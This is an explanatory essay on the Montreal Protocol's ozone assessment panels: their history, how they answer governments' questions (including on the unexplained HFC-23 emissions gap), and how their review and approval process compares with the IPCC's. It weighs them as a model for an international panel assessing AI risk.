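# Ozone assessment panels as a model for assessing AI risk

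## The ozone treaty, its expert panels and the proposal to copy them for AI

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its member states, called the parties, meet every year to make decisions. Since 1990 they have drawn on panels of experts who report on the state of the ozone layer, how ozone loss affects people and ecosystems, and how soon industry can stop using each chemical. These panels are one possible model for a body that would assess the risks of artificial intelligence. Most discussions of such a body start from the much larger Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

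### The ozone layer and what destroys it

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. It is a pollutant near the ground, but higher up it is useful because it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The ozone layer lies in the stratosphere, 9 to 22 miles (about 14 to 35 kilometres) up, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). When the layer thins, more ultraviolet light reaches the surface. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaty, lists skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage among the consequences.

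The main culprits are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once put into refrigerators and spray cans, along with related gases that contain bromine. The treaty's general term for them is ozone-depleting substances (ODS). CFCs were attractive because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Air currents eventually carry them into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned of the danger in 1974, and they shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, as WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) recounts. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency.)

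A free chlorine atom destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom first pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. The captured atom then joins a loose oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine, unchanged, to start again. The chlorine can repeat this cycle thousands of times before some other reaction binds it, so a few parts per billion are enough to thin the ozone layer. Bromine works in a similar way.

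The damage is worst over Antarctica. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air there, and the air gets cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into reactive ones, which destroy ozone quickly when sunlight returns in spring. The region of severe thinning that forms each year is called the ozone hole. The US ocean and weather agency, NOAA (2026), measured the year's low over the South Pole, 105 Dobson units, on October 17, 2026. That is equivalent to a layer of pure ozone about a millimetre thick at ground-level pressure, roughly a third of the global average.

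These gases also stay in the air for a very long time. Once emissions stop, the share of a gas remaining after t years is about e^(−t/τ), where τ is the gas's atmospheric lifetime. For CFC-12, a common refrigerant, τ is around 100 years, so about 60% would remain 50 years after emissions stopped, and nobody has a practical way to remove it.

Delay therefore does lasting harm, because every extra year of emissions adds to a stock that goes on destroying ozone for generations. Governments adopted the treaty in 1987, yet the level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked only around 2000. It has since declined by about a third relative to the levels before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. If governments had waited for the full harm to show, they would have made decades more of it unavoidable.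 They had to act on forecasts, and they needed someone to judge which forecasts were reliable.

### The treaty and its three panels

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) describes the Vienna Convention of 1985 as the first step in protecting the ozone layer. In this framework agreement, states promised to cooperate on research and monitoring but accepted no limits on particular chemicals. Governments added limits in the Montreal Protocol, which they adopted under the Convention on September 16, 1987. Every UN member state has since joined both.

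The parties can tighten the Protocol by amendment or by adjustment. An amendment can bring new chemicals under control, but it binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment speeds up the schedule for chemicals already on the list and binds every party without further ratification. The latest major amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs do little harm to ozone but are strong greenhouse gases, and WMO estimates that compliance with the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

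The expert panels have their basis in the treaty itself. Article 6 obliges the parties to assess their control measures at least every four years from 1990, "on the basis of available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information", and to convene panels of experts for the purpose. There are three today:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) judges the state of the ozone layer, the gases that affect it, and how both are likely to change.
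- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel (EEAP) judges what ozone loss and ultraviolet light do to health and ecosystems.
- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) judges what can replace each chemical, at what cost, and how fast each use can end.

Each panel writes a major report every four years. The parties set the questions beforehand in written terms of reference and receive the reports before the annual meetings where they consider changing the treaty. They also ask the panels to raise any significant development the questions don't cover.

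The panels also receive smaller requests between their main assessments. In July 2026, delegates received TEAP's initial assessment of how much money the Multilateral Fund would need for 2027 to 2029, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The fund helps developing countries meet their obligations. The panel's figures gave the negotiators a starting point, but they still had to bargain. The Ozone Secretariat reported that talks in November ran into the early hours of a Saturday morning before the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million was new money.

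### How far the recovery has come

Meg Seki, head of the Ozone Secretariat, said at the November 2026 meeting that the parties had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer's recovery is much less advanced, for the reasons above. Recovery usually means a return to the ozone levels of 1980, before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 assessment projected that return at around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 for the Arctic and 2066 for the Antarctic, provided that current policies stay in place. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the assessment's home page, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

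These dates are projections, and the signs of recovery so far are uneven. The fall in chlorine and bromine is much better established than the rise in ozone. WMO reported in 2022 that ozone was recovering over the Antarctic and in the upper stratosphere. It found no sign of recovery in the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions, although models simulate a small recovery there at middle latitudes. It had low confidence in the limited evidence that the total amount of ozone overhead was recovering outside the Antarctic.

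A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence for or against recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades. At its worst, 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of about 9.6 million square miles (25 million square kilometres) at the height of the season. NOAA scientists attribute its size to the weather, specifically an unusually strong polar vortex that kept a larger area cold enough for ozone destruction. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels. The Ozone Secretariat adds that ozone inside the hole did not fall as low as in the most depleted years of the early 2000s.

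A more serious worry is that the Protocol's limits do not apply to feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. The negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% of this material would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from these exempt uses are now slowing the recovery. *Repair delayed* (2026), in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports that feedstock emissions and space debris together could delay recovery by up to a decade, towards the 2070s. That setback would be modest compared with the damage unlimited CFC production would have done.

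### What counts as a scientific assessment

The feedstock problem illustrates what the panels do and don't do. In a scientific assessment, a body of experts judges what existing research shows, to inform decision-makers. WMO says its ozone assessment "assembles and assesses the best available scientific knowledge".

The study by Reimann and colleagues is new research rather than an assessment. It presents one team's case, which other teams may dispute. An assessment panel considers a study like this alongside all the others on the subject, judges how reliable they are, and states how confident it is in its conclusions. The SAP did this for feedstocks in 2022 and concluded that ending the emissions, as estimated at the time, could return chlorine and bromine at middle latitudes to their 1980 levels almost four years sooner.

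The panel did not tell anyone to end them. Whether to narrow the exemption is a regulatory question for the parties, who also have to consider costs and which countries would bear them.

Research and assessment are not completely separate. Assessment authors run their own scenarios, and some researchers are also assessment authors. Stefan Reimann, for example, was a lead author of the 2022 assessment's chapter on scenarios and information for policymakers. This is hard to avoid in a small field, where the people best able to judge the research are mostly the people who do it. Keeping assessment separate from regulation matters more. Experts who also set the rules would come under pressure to skew their findings towards the rules they prefer, and governments would have a strong reason to control who the experts are.

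### The proposal for AI

Governments that want to manage the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have a similar need. The research is scattered and moves quickly, much of it comes from the companies that build the models, and experts disagree about how large the dangers are. Two international efforts already try to summarize the evidence. The UN General Assembly established a 40-member scientific panel in August 2025, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the experts who write the International AI Safety Report. There is still disagreement about what kind of institution should do this work.

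The most familiar suggestion is "an IPCC for AI", a natural choice because the IPCC is the best-known scientific assessment body in the world. WMO and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988 to assess research on the causes and effects of climate change and the possible responses to it. Its members are governments. Hundreds of scientists write its reports, and the member governments approve the summaries line by line. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes how, in October 2026, the members failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when to publish the next reports. The dispute doesn't discredit the science in the reports, but it shows that governments can delay an assessment before the scientists have finished writing it.

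The ozone panels are about as old as the IPCC and much smaller, but they differ more in purpose. They serve the parties to the Montreal Protocol, who need answers to specific questions before making decisions, such as whether a substitute works, how much money a fund needs, or why the air holds more of a gas than reported emissions would explain. A similar panel for AI would be a small group of experts who answer written questions from governments on a fixed schedule and leave the decisions to those governments. AI has no comparable treaty, so it is unclear who would ask the questions and how they would use the answers.

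The case for the ozone model rests on three claims, and none of them is obviously true.

The first claim is that such a panel is faster. The major ozone reports give this little support, since they come only every four years, which is a long time in AI. If the claim holds, it must be because of the shorter work done between those reports. One example is the update on HFC-23 that SAP and TEAP gave the November 2026 meeting. HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas, and there is more of it in the atmosphere than countries' reports can explain. The parties responded by asking SAP for further analysis.

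The second claim is that a panel of this kind is more independent of governments. Governments write the questions, and NOAA, NASA and the European Commission are among the sponsors of the ozone assessment, so the claim can only be about whether governments can change the answers once the experts have written them.

Finally, supporters can argue that governments use a panel's answers more often when they have asked for them and have a decision to make. The record is mixed even for ozone. In 2022 the SAP warned that gaps in regional monitoring limit scientists' ability to trace emissions to their source. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties discussed new monitoring stations in Kigali four years later and acknowledged that the issue was important, but adopted no decision because they could not agree on how to run the stations. Where the parties did follow advice, the design of the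 panels may not be the reason. A fairly small number of companies made most CFCs, and substitutes were found for most uses, so the advice may have been easier to take than advice about AI would be.

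## How the ozone treaty and its scientific assessments shaped each other

Diplomats who negotiated the Montreal Protocol tend to give scientists much of the credit for it. Some scholars disagree and think commercial interests mattered more than scientific assessments. The order of events settles part of this disagreement.

### From a hypothesis to a treaty, 1974 to 1987

Concern about the ozone layer began in the early 1970s, when researchers studying a possible fleet of supersonic airliners found that nitrogen compounds in the exhaust could destroy ozone. Albritton and Kuijpers (1999) recount this in *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels*, as part of a review of the panels' first decade. In 1973, while studying emissions from NASA rockets, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone too, but they knew of very little chlorine in the ozone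 layer. A year later Molina and Rowland identified a large and growing source, CFCs.

This was still a hypothesis, and nobody had measured any loss of ozone caused by CFCs, but some governments acted on it. In 1977 the US Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency the power to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and so endanger health. The agency did not have to prove the damage first. In the late 1970s US regulators banned CFCs in most spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The sacrifice was small because consumers could switch to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays.

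International action then stalled for several years. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later told a Senate committee that the computer models gave varying and sometimes contradictory predictions each time researchers refined them (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). A government that wanted to wait could always point to this uncertainty. Governments also relied on different experts. The US Congress commissioned several studies from the National Academy of Sciences, while the European Community based its position largely on data from a few chemical companies. Benedick's team once came across an official Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

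Meanwhile, CFC production was growing again. In 1984, US and world production passed the levels from before the spray-can bans, according to *Edward A. Parson. 1993. Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2011), a blog summary of a 1993 book chapter by Edward Parson, who studies environmental policy. Companies had stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s.

In 1984 NASA and NOAA launched a joint assessment with WMO, the UN Environment Programme, the European Commission and others to replace the competing accounts with a shared one. About 150 scientists from various countries worked on it for more than a year and produced *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, three volumes of nearly 1,100 pages. Experts could not yet distinguish any ozone loss caused by CFCs from natural variation, but they expected substantial losses within decades if emissions kept growing. They also expected recovery to take decades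 or centuries.

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, while that work was still going on. Two months later British scientists published measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica showing springtime ozone about 40% lower than in the 1960s. This was the ozone hole, and no model had predicted it. American and Japanese satellites had passed over it for years, but programmers had set the satellites' computers to discard readings so far below the expected range. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica had roughly tripled from its natural level with no visible effect on ozone before the collapse began.

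When formal negotiations opened in December 1986, most scientists regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. The limited measurements of ultraviolet light at the ground showed a decrease. Governments nevertheless agreed in September 1987 that industrial countries would cut their production and consumption of the five main CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1999, and they gave developing countries a grace period.

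### The evidence that came after the treaty

While diplomats negotiated the final compromises in Montreal, scientists were flying instruments through the ozone hole in a converted spy plane. About two weeks after the signing, they announced preliminary results showing large amounts of chlorine and the deepest seasonal ozone loss so far.

In March 1988 the international Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone had also fallen over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986. Neil Harris, then a doctoral student of Rowland's, analyzed the ground station data and explained the work years later to the historian Brysse (2009) in the oral history *Neil Harris*. Much of the data was old, but earlier studies had averaged over the whole year and given less weight to the winter months because winter readings vary more. This hid the losses, which were largest in winter. Harris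 took the long record from Arosa in Switzerland, which starts in 1926, and compared the average for each month before and after 1970. The comparison showed a winter decline, which also appeared at stations in North America.

The panel also had to decide which instruments were reliable. A NOAA scientist had maintained the reference instrument for the ground stations since the 1960s, and he took the group through his calibrations in such detail that nobody could find a fault. The NASA members had arrived confident in their satellite, but when they went back and checked it, they found that one of its optical parts had degraded and was distorting the readings. Harris thinks this is where an assessment improves on ordinary peer review. A reviewer of a single paper mainly asks whether its reasoning is sound, while an assessment panel also has to ask whether the paper's result fits with the other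 evidence.

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the CFC producers DuPont and Imperial Chemical Industries endorsed a complete phase-out of CFCs. In May 1989, 80 countries signed a declaration in Helsinki in favour of ending CFCs by 2000. The parties to the treaty held their first meeting there the same month and endorsed the creation of its expert panels. The scientific panel produced its first assessment later that year. In London in 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut with a full phase-out and added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and ten more CFCs to the list of controlled chemicals.

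### The dispute over what caused the treaty

Benedick considered science "the indispensable element" in the treaty's success. Governments began with positions that seemed irreconcilable, and Benedick argued that they could settle only once scientists from many countries had produced data and analysis that everyone accepted. The political scientist Peter Haas argued similarly in 1992, describing the ozone scientists as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and bring it to their governments.

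In *Ozone and climate governance*, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2018) disputes the linear model, the belief that knowledge flows naturally into policy. The Ozone Trends Panel, which supplied perhaps the most important evidence of long-term depletion, reported after governments had signed the treaty. Grundmann adds, citing the political scientist Karen Litfin's 1994 book *Ozone Discourses*, that even this panel agreed only that ozone was declining, not on why.

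Grundmann's own explanation starts with the spray-can ban, which shrank American producers' home market. They complained that it gave European competitors an unfair advantage. A treaty would put everyone under the same limits. This may be why American producers began supporting international controls in 1986 while European producers continued to resist them. It also helped that five companies in four countries dominated world production and that cheap substitutes were becoming available for many uses.

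The two accounts contradict each other on the 1988 report, which Benedick says implicated CFCs beyond dispute. They may be describing different ozone losses. In their list of what scientists learned between 1987 and 1990, Albritton and Kuijpers say that researchers attributed the Antarctic hole to man-made chlorine and bromine. For the northern hemisphere, they mention only that researchers detected a downward trend. So the cause of the hole was much clearer than the cause of the smaller losses elsewhere.

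The Ozone Trends Panel and the treaty's own panels came too late to have caused the agreement that governments signed in 1987. Benedick doesn't claim that they caused it, and he stresses that the treaty rested on unproven theory. The remaining claim is about the joint assessment of 1985, which did come in time. The assessment gave negotiators a common forecast without proof, and that could well have been enough to make a bargain possible. But its timing doesn't establish that it made the difference, and Benedick is an interested witness.

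The commercial explanation also has a timing problem. By 1986 American producers had been at a disadvantage for most of a decade, and for most of that time they had fought further regulation. Yet in September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs, accepted international controls. Something must have changed by then, and the joint assessment and the discovery of the ozone hole are obvious candidates. American industry evidently took the research seriously. When the British government stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had found the hole, the US Chemical Manufacturers Association paid for it instead.

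But European producers could read the same research and were not persuaded by it. Most plausibly, the science explains why controls came up for negotiation in 1986, and commercial position explains much of who wanted them. Science also had a role in the spray-can ban, which Rowland had campaigned for based on a hypothesis published three years before Congress acted. This is stronger evidence that scientists mattered than that a unified assessment did.

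The case that assessments shaped the treaty is stronger for the London decisions of 1990, which followed clear new evidence. Even then, the 80 countries in Helsinki had set the goal of ending CFCs before the treaty's panels had delivered anything. The panels could still influence the details, such as which other chemicals to add and how fast each use could end. According to the blog summary, Parson considers expert assessment and regular treaty review decisive for the stronger controls of the 1990s. Strengthening the controls was a substantial achievement, but it depended on a treaty already being in place.

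### How the parties turn a report into law

Article 6 of the Protocol provides for that strengthening by requiring a review of the control measures "at least every four years". At least a year before each review, the parties must convene "appropriate panels of experts" and "determine the composition and terms of reference of any such panels". The panels then have a year to report their conclusions through the Ozone Secretariat.

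Under this text, the parties assess the control measures, and the panels only report to them. Albritton and Kuijpers see this as the step that separated the assessment process from political decisions. The parties also have a good deal of power over the experts, since the text lets them decide who sits on the panels and what the panels work on.

The parties can act on a report much faster when the chemical in question is already on the treaty's list. They can then respond to a new finding at their next annual meeting with an adjustment, which no national parliament has to vote on, instead of an amendment that each state has to ratify. The parties agreed to the Kigali Amendment on HFCs in October 2016, it entered into force in January 2019, and it had 176 of a possible 198 ratifications by November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Regular assessments would be much less useful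 if every change in the numbers took another decade to ratify.

Over the 1990s the parties used both tools repeatedly. Albritton and Kuijpers set the scientists' findings beside the decisions that followed and estimated what each round did to the future level of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere:

| Decisions | New findings beforehand | What the parties changed | Projected chlorine and bromine |
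|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Chlorine and bromine cause the ozone hole; ozone is falling in the northern winter | Phase-out dates; more CFCs and two solvents added | Much slower growth between 2000 and 2040 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Losses at middle latitudes in both hemispheres, and in summer too | Earlier phase-outs; limits on methyl bromide and on HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs | A peak for the first time, though growth could resume much later |
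| Vienna, 1995, and Montreal, 1997 | Growth of ozone-depleting gases in the lower atmosphere is slowing | Caps or phase-outs for every listed chemical and every party | No return to growth, if all parties comply |

The sequence is consistent with the idea that assessments drove the decisions, but technology was also advancing. By 1992 experts had identified enough substitutes to make a near-complete phase-out of CFCs possible by 1995 to 1997, and many multinational companies were ahead of the treaty's timetable. Tighter limits were becoming cheaper while the evidence for them was getting stronger, and the table can't separate the effect of lower costs from that of stronger evidence.

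In the early 1990s, scientists identified methyl bromide, a fumigant that farmers and shippers use against pests, as a significant destroyer of ozone. In 1992, the UN Environment Programme published a special supplement on its chemistry, uses and economics. The parties amended the treaty that year to cover it, at first with only a freeze for developed countries. They then set and sped up its phase-out through adjustments in 1995 and 1997.

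The estimate of how harmful it was kept changing in the meantime. Scientists compare chemicals by their ozone depletion potential (ODP):

ODP of a gas = ozone lost per tonne of the gas emitted ÷ ozone lost per tonne of CFC-11 emitted

CFC-11 has an ozone depletion potential (ODP) of 1 by definition. The 1994 assessment put methyl bromide's ODP at 0.6, and the parties relied on that figure when they agreed to phase it out. The 1998 assessment then lowered the estimate to 0.4, which suggested that the earlier figure was 50% too high.

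The phase-out does not cover methyl bromide used for quarantine and for treating goods before shipment, uses for which the technology panel had not found alternatives by the late 1990s. In its 2022 assessment, WMO calculated that ending those emissions would return chlorine and bromine at middle latitudes to their 1980 levels two years sooner, and noted that earlier assessments had reported the same thing. Scientists can repeat this finding every four years, but only the parties can remove the exemption.

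### How the parties ask their questions

The terms of reference for the 2022 scientific assessment give a good picture of what the parties want to know. They agreed them in Rome in November 2019 as Decision XXXI/2. (The Roman numeral is the number of the meeting and the other is the number of the decision.) The list had eight items:

- the state of the ozone layer and its future
- ozone at the poles and worldwide, including the Antarctic hole and losses in the Arctic
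- trends in the relevant gases, with a comparison of top-down estimates of emissions (from measurements of the air) and bottom-up estimates (from what countries and companies report)
- whether the observations are consistent with reported production and consumption
- how ozone and climate affect each other, including possible policy scenarios
- early identification of any other important issue
- the possible effect on ozone of solar radiation management, meaning schemes to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight
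- any newly detected substances that matter for the treaty

Several of these are standing questions that the panel would have answered anyway, but others arose from particular concerns. Scientists had recently discovered unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, and the parties explicitly asked for help with unidentified sources and with discrepancies between reports and measurements. The question about solar radiation management led the panel to write a new kind of chapter. In it, the panel found that spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere could deepen the Antarctic ozone hole and delay recovery, but that large gaps in knowledge prevented a firmer answer.

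None of the eight items is a request for the scientists to say what the parties should do. The closest is the request for policy scenarios, which scientists can answer conditionally, for example by estimating how many years sooner ozone would recover if emissions of a particular gas stopped. The panel reported on both methyl bromide and feedstocks this way.

The process is slow. The parties settled the questions at their Rome meeting in November 2019, set a deadline of December 31, 2022 for the report, and planned to consider it during 2023. An issue that came up just after the meeting could have waited years to be covered in a major assessment.

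A clause that the parties repeat in the terms of reference partly makes up for this. It refers to Decision IV/13, from the 1992 Copenhagen meeting, and invites the panels to raise matters that nobody asked about. The panels judge what qualifies. This matters because the parties can't ask about something they have never heard of, and some of them might prefer not to ask about an awkward subject. But the clause doesn't oblige anyone to respond. When the parties want to follow something up between major reports, they adopt a separate decision with its own questions and a deadline, usually the next annual meeting.

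### HFC-23, a gap that nobody can explain

They have now done this five years in a row for HFC-23, the greenhouse gas that is more abundant in the air than countries' reports can account for. IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, describes it as the longest-lived and most potent of the HFCs. Most of it is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant also used to make other chemicals. Under the Kigali Amendment, states that produce HCFC-22 have to destroy the by-product as far as practicable, so emissions should be low if they all comply.

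The 2022 assessment reported that global emissions of HFC-23 were as much as eight times larger than expected. That November, in Decision XXXIV/7, the parties asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel which chemical processes generate the gas and how much of it escapes. At a side event in July 2023, Steve Montzka presented newer figures for the Scientific Assessment Panel, which put 2019 emissions at about 17,200 tonnes, compared with the 2,200 tonnes implied by reports of countries' control efforts. An industry website summarized the talk in *A review of current understanding of HFC-23 emissions and contributing source processes* (2023).

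The parties followed up in October 2023 with Decision XXXV/7, which divided the questions between the panels by expertise. They asked the SAP for an update on HFC-23 emissions and atmospheric concentrations, including the methods used to determine them. They asked TEAP for HFC-23 consumption by country and sector, and for the amounts that factories making HCFC-22 generated and released. They also invited parties to submit relevant information by March 2024.

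Both panels reported within the year but could not close the gap. According to TEAP's presentation *MOP37 TEAP HFC 23 Emissions* (2025), the parties asked for an update in 2024 and asked governments to provide more information voluntarily. The 2025 updates left the main conclusion unchanged, with 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year unaccounted for. Some delegates at that year's meeting questioned the point of requesting the same reports again, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, while others replied that the gap was too large to drop the issue. The parties then requested additional analysis of the discrepancy and a description of any gaps in the data in Decision XXXVII/2.

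The answer came in September 2026. It was TEAP's report, but the SAP supplied atmospheric figures from its own 2026 assessment, which was not yet out. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) builds up the bottom-up total step by step:

| HFC-23, recent years | Tonnes per year |
|---|---|
| Generated in making HCFCs and HFCs, before any destruction (2024) | 23,809 |
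| Reported as emitted from that production (2024) | 1,003 |
| TEAP's estimate for other known sources | 500–2,500 |
| Bottom-up total | about 1,500–3,500 |
| Top-down estimate from the atmosphere (2022 to 2024) | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

According to the reported figures, factories let about 4% of the by-product escape. If these factories explained the whole gap, and the figure for the amount generated is right, about half of it would have to be escaping.

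The panels checked whether something other than incomplete reporting could explain the gap. Some HFC-23 forms in the air when other gases break down, but the Scientific Assessment Panel puts this at less than about 200 tonnes a year. The uncertainty in the atmospheric estimate is far too small to account for the gap, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) thinks the same is true of errors in its figures for minor sources. No known source, alone or combined with others, appears able to make up the difference. TEAP answers to the countries that report the data, yet it concludes fairly bluntly that about 10,000 tonnes a year "cannot currently be explained" and that this raises a question about whether the data are complete.

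The American environmental group NRDC noted in 2024 that the gap opened around 2014, when reported emissions dropped but the atmospheric trend did not follow. It also cited studies suggesting that eastern and northern China could account for 20 to 50% of the gap. China has about two-thirds of the world's HCFC production. In 2025, TEAP told delegates that a UN scheme that gave factories credits for destroying HFC-23 had ended in 2015, but stressed that any link to the gap would be speculative. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says in *An urgent need to reduce emissions* that the gap raises concerns about compliance with the Kigali Amendment.

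In Kigali in November 2026, the parties adopted a decision that encourages countries to voluntarily share emissions data derived from observations and asks the Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) for further analysis. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at the same meeting the parties failed to agree on proposals to improve licensing and data reporting, even as optional tools.

The parties had asked a precise question and received a clear answer on the main point, but they still chose not to bind themselves to anything. One reason may be that the panels can say with confidence that some 10,000 tonnes a year are missing from the reports, but not which countries most of it comes from. New monitoring stations might help identify them, but are delayed by negotiations over how to run them. Until that changes, a government that under-reports its emissions can support another round of analysis with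 little risk to itself.

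## How an ozone assessment is written and approved, compared with an IPCC report

The case for copying the ozone panels rests partly on two claims: that such a panel is faster than the IPCC, and that governments have less influence over its answers. The best test of both is the Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP), because its reports are the closest ozone equivalent of the IPCC's. (The technology panel, TEAP, works differently and draws heavily on experts from industry.)

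### Choosing the authors

Four co-chairs lead the SAP. According to WMO, they began work on the 2022 assessment early in 2020, a few months after the parties had settled the questions in Rome. Governments could suggest experts from their own countries, and the co-chairs considered those suggestions. The co-chairs and five other scientists then formed a steering committee, which proposed authors and reviewers and helped plan the report.

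In November 2020 the organizers sent a draft outline to many scientists and policymakers, asking for comments and more names. They then recruited two lead authors and a team of co-authors for each of the seven chapters. By April 2021 the committee and the lead authors had revised the chapter outlines in online meetings. The scientists volunteered their time.

Organizers used to choose authors more informally. Neil Harris, who worked on the Ozone Trends Panel as a doctoral student, told Brysse that in the 1980s the organizers seem to have picked someone to head each chapter, who then picked a team. Today they also have to consider nationality, gender and age. Harris sees the point of a varied group, partly because newcomers bring a fresh view, but finds the modern process more bureaucratic and less fun.

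One objection to the panel is that too few of its authors come from developing countries. About 230 scientists from 30 countries helped write or review the 2022 assessment, so most of the treaty's 198 parties had nobody involved. Only one of the four co-chairs, Bonfils Safari of the University of Rwanda, came from a developing country. The same is true of the 2026 assessment, and two of its other three co-chairs work for US government agencies.

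In the decision that set the questions for 2022, the parties encouraged the panels to "closely involve relevant scientists" from developing countries and to aim for regional and gender balance. In the preface to the 2022 report, the co-chairs write that participants came from both the developed and the developing world. They add that experts from developing countries bring a special perspective and that taking part helps to build scientific capacity. They don't address how much influence developing countries have.

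The imbalance in where authors come from may also weaken the science. The panel has trouble tracing emissions from regions where nobody monitors the air, and the Ozone Secretariat says the regions that most need new monitoring stations are in the Global South. Adding authors from those regions might help the panel interpret the existing data, though it wouldn't fill the gaps.

### Drafts, reviewers and a cut-off for new papers

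The 2022 assessment went through four drafts between August 2021 and September 2022. More than 100 outside experts reviewed the first drafts and sent over 3,500 comments. Each chapter also had review editors, whose job was to make sure the authors dealt properly with every comment.

This is much more scrutiny than a journal article gets. Harris notes that a typical paper has two reviewers, who can't question its author directly, while the whole chapter team and several reviewers examine the papers in an assessment. Harris attributes more than half of the improvement to the number of people involved. Others in the group often spot a mistake that one careful reader has missed.

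NOAA has published a detailed calendar for the 2026 assessment:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Organizers circulate a discussion paper and appoint lead authors |
| January–February 2025 | Chapter teams form |
| April 7, 2025 | Rough "zero-order" drafts due, a week before the lead authors meet in York |
| September–October 2025 | Outside experts review the first full drafts |
| November–December 2025 | Authors and review editors work through the comments |
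| January 31, 2026 | Second drafts due |
| Late April 2026 | Outside experts review the second drafts |
| June 1, 2026 | Journals must have accepted every paper that the report cites |
| June 30, 2026 | Final draft of the main report due |
| July 20–24, 2026 | The panel meets in Geneva to review the executive summary |
| September 2026 | Executive summary due |
| December 31, 2026 | Full report due |

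The steering committee also reads each full draft before the outside reviewers do. The 55-page executive summary is already out. The full report has not appeared, and NOAA's home page for the assessment still gives its release date as the end of 2026. An updated set of questions and answers for general readers should follow in early 2027.

The June 1 rule keeps the report from relying on a result that a journal later rejects, but it also stops the authors from using the newest work, however important it is. Harris's analysis of falling ozone in the northern winter appeared in the Ozone Trends Panel's report before Harris reworked it into a thesis. Harris told Brysse that the order would have to be reversed today. The panel published the analysis while governments were deciding whether to tighten the treaty. Under the current rule, the analysis might have had to wait.

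The newest papers in the 2026 assessment will be about seven months old when the full report comes out. If the next assessment appears at the end of 2030, they will be four and a half years old by then.

### Who approves the summary

Few officials will read a 500-page report on atmospheric chemistry, so the wording of the summary matters a lot. In July 2022, 74 people met for five days at WMO's headquarters in Geneva to settle that wording. They went through the steering committee's draft line by line, revised and approved it, and drafted a two-page list of highlights.

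The steering committee, the chapters' lead authors and the review editors attended the meeting, together with some co-authors, reviewers and invited experts. The lead authors chose which co-authors came, and the review editors chose the reviewers. Including reviewers gives people who have criticized the chapters a say in how the panel summarizes them. National delegations had no role in the approval, although some of the scientists worked for government agencies.

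The IPCC also approves its summaries line by line, but its member governments do this together with a group of the authors. This is the most important difference between the two procedures. Any government can seek to negotiate a sentence it dislikes. An ordinary IPCC business meeting in Bangkok in March 2026 drew about 330 participants, including representatives of 106 member countries (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

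In April 2014, governments removed figures from the summary of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions because the figures grouped countries by income. David Victor, one of the report's authors, and two colleagues described the episode in the journal *Science* that year. The material stayed in the full report, but the summary was the part that ministers and journalists were most likely to read.

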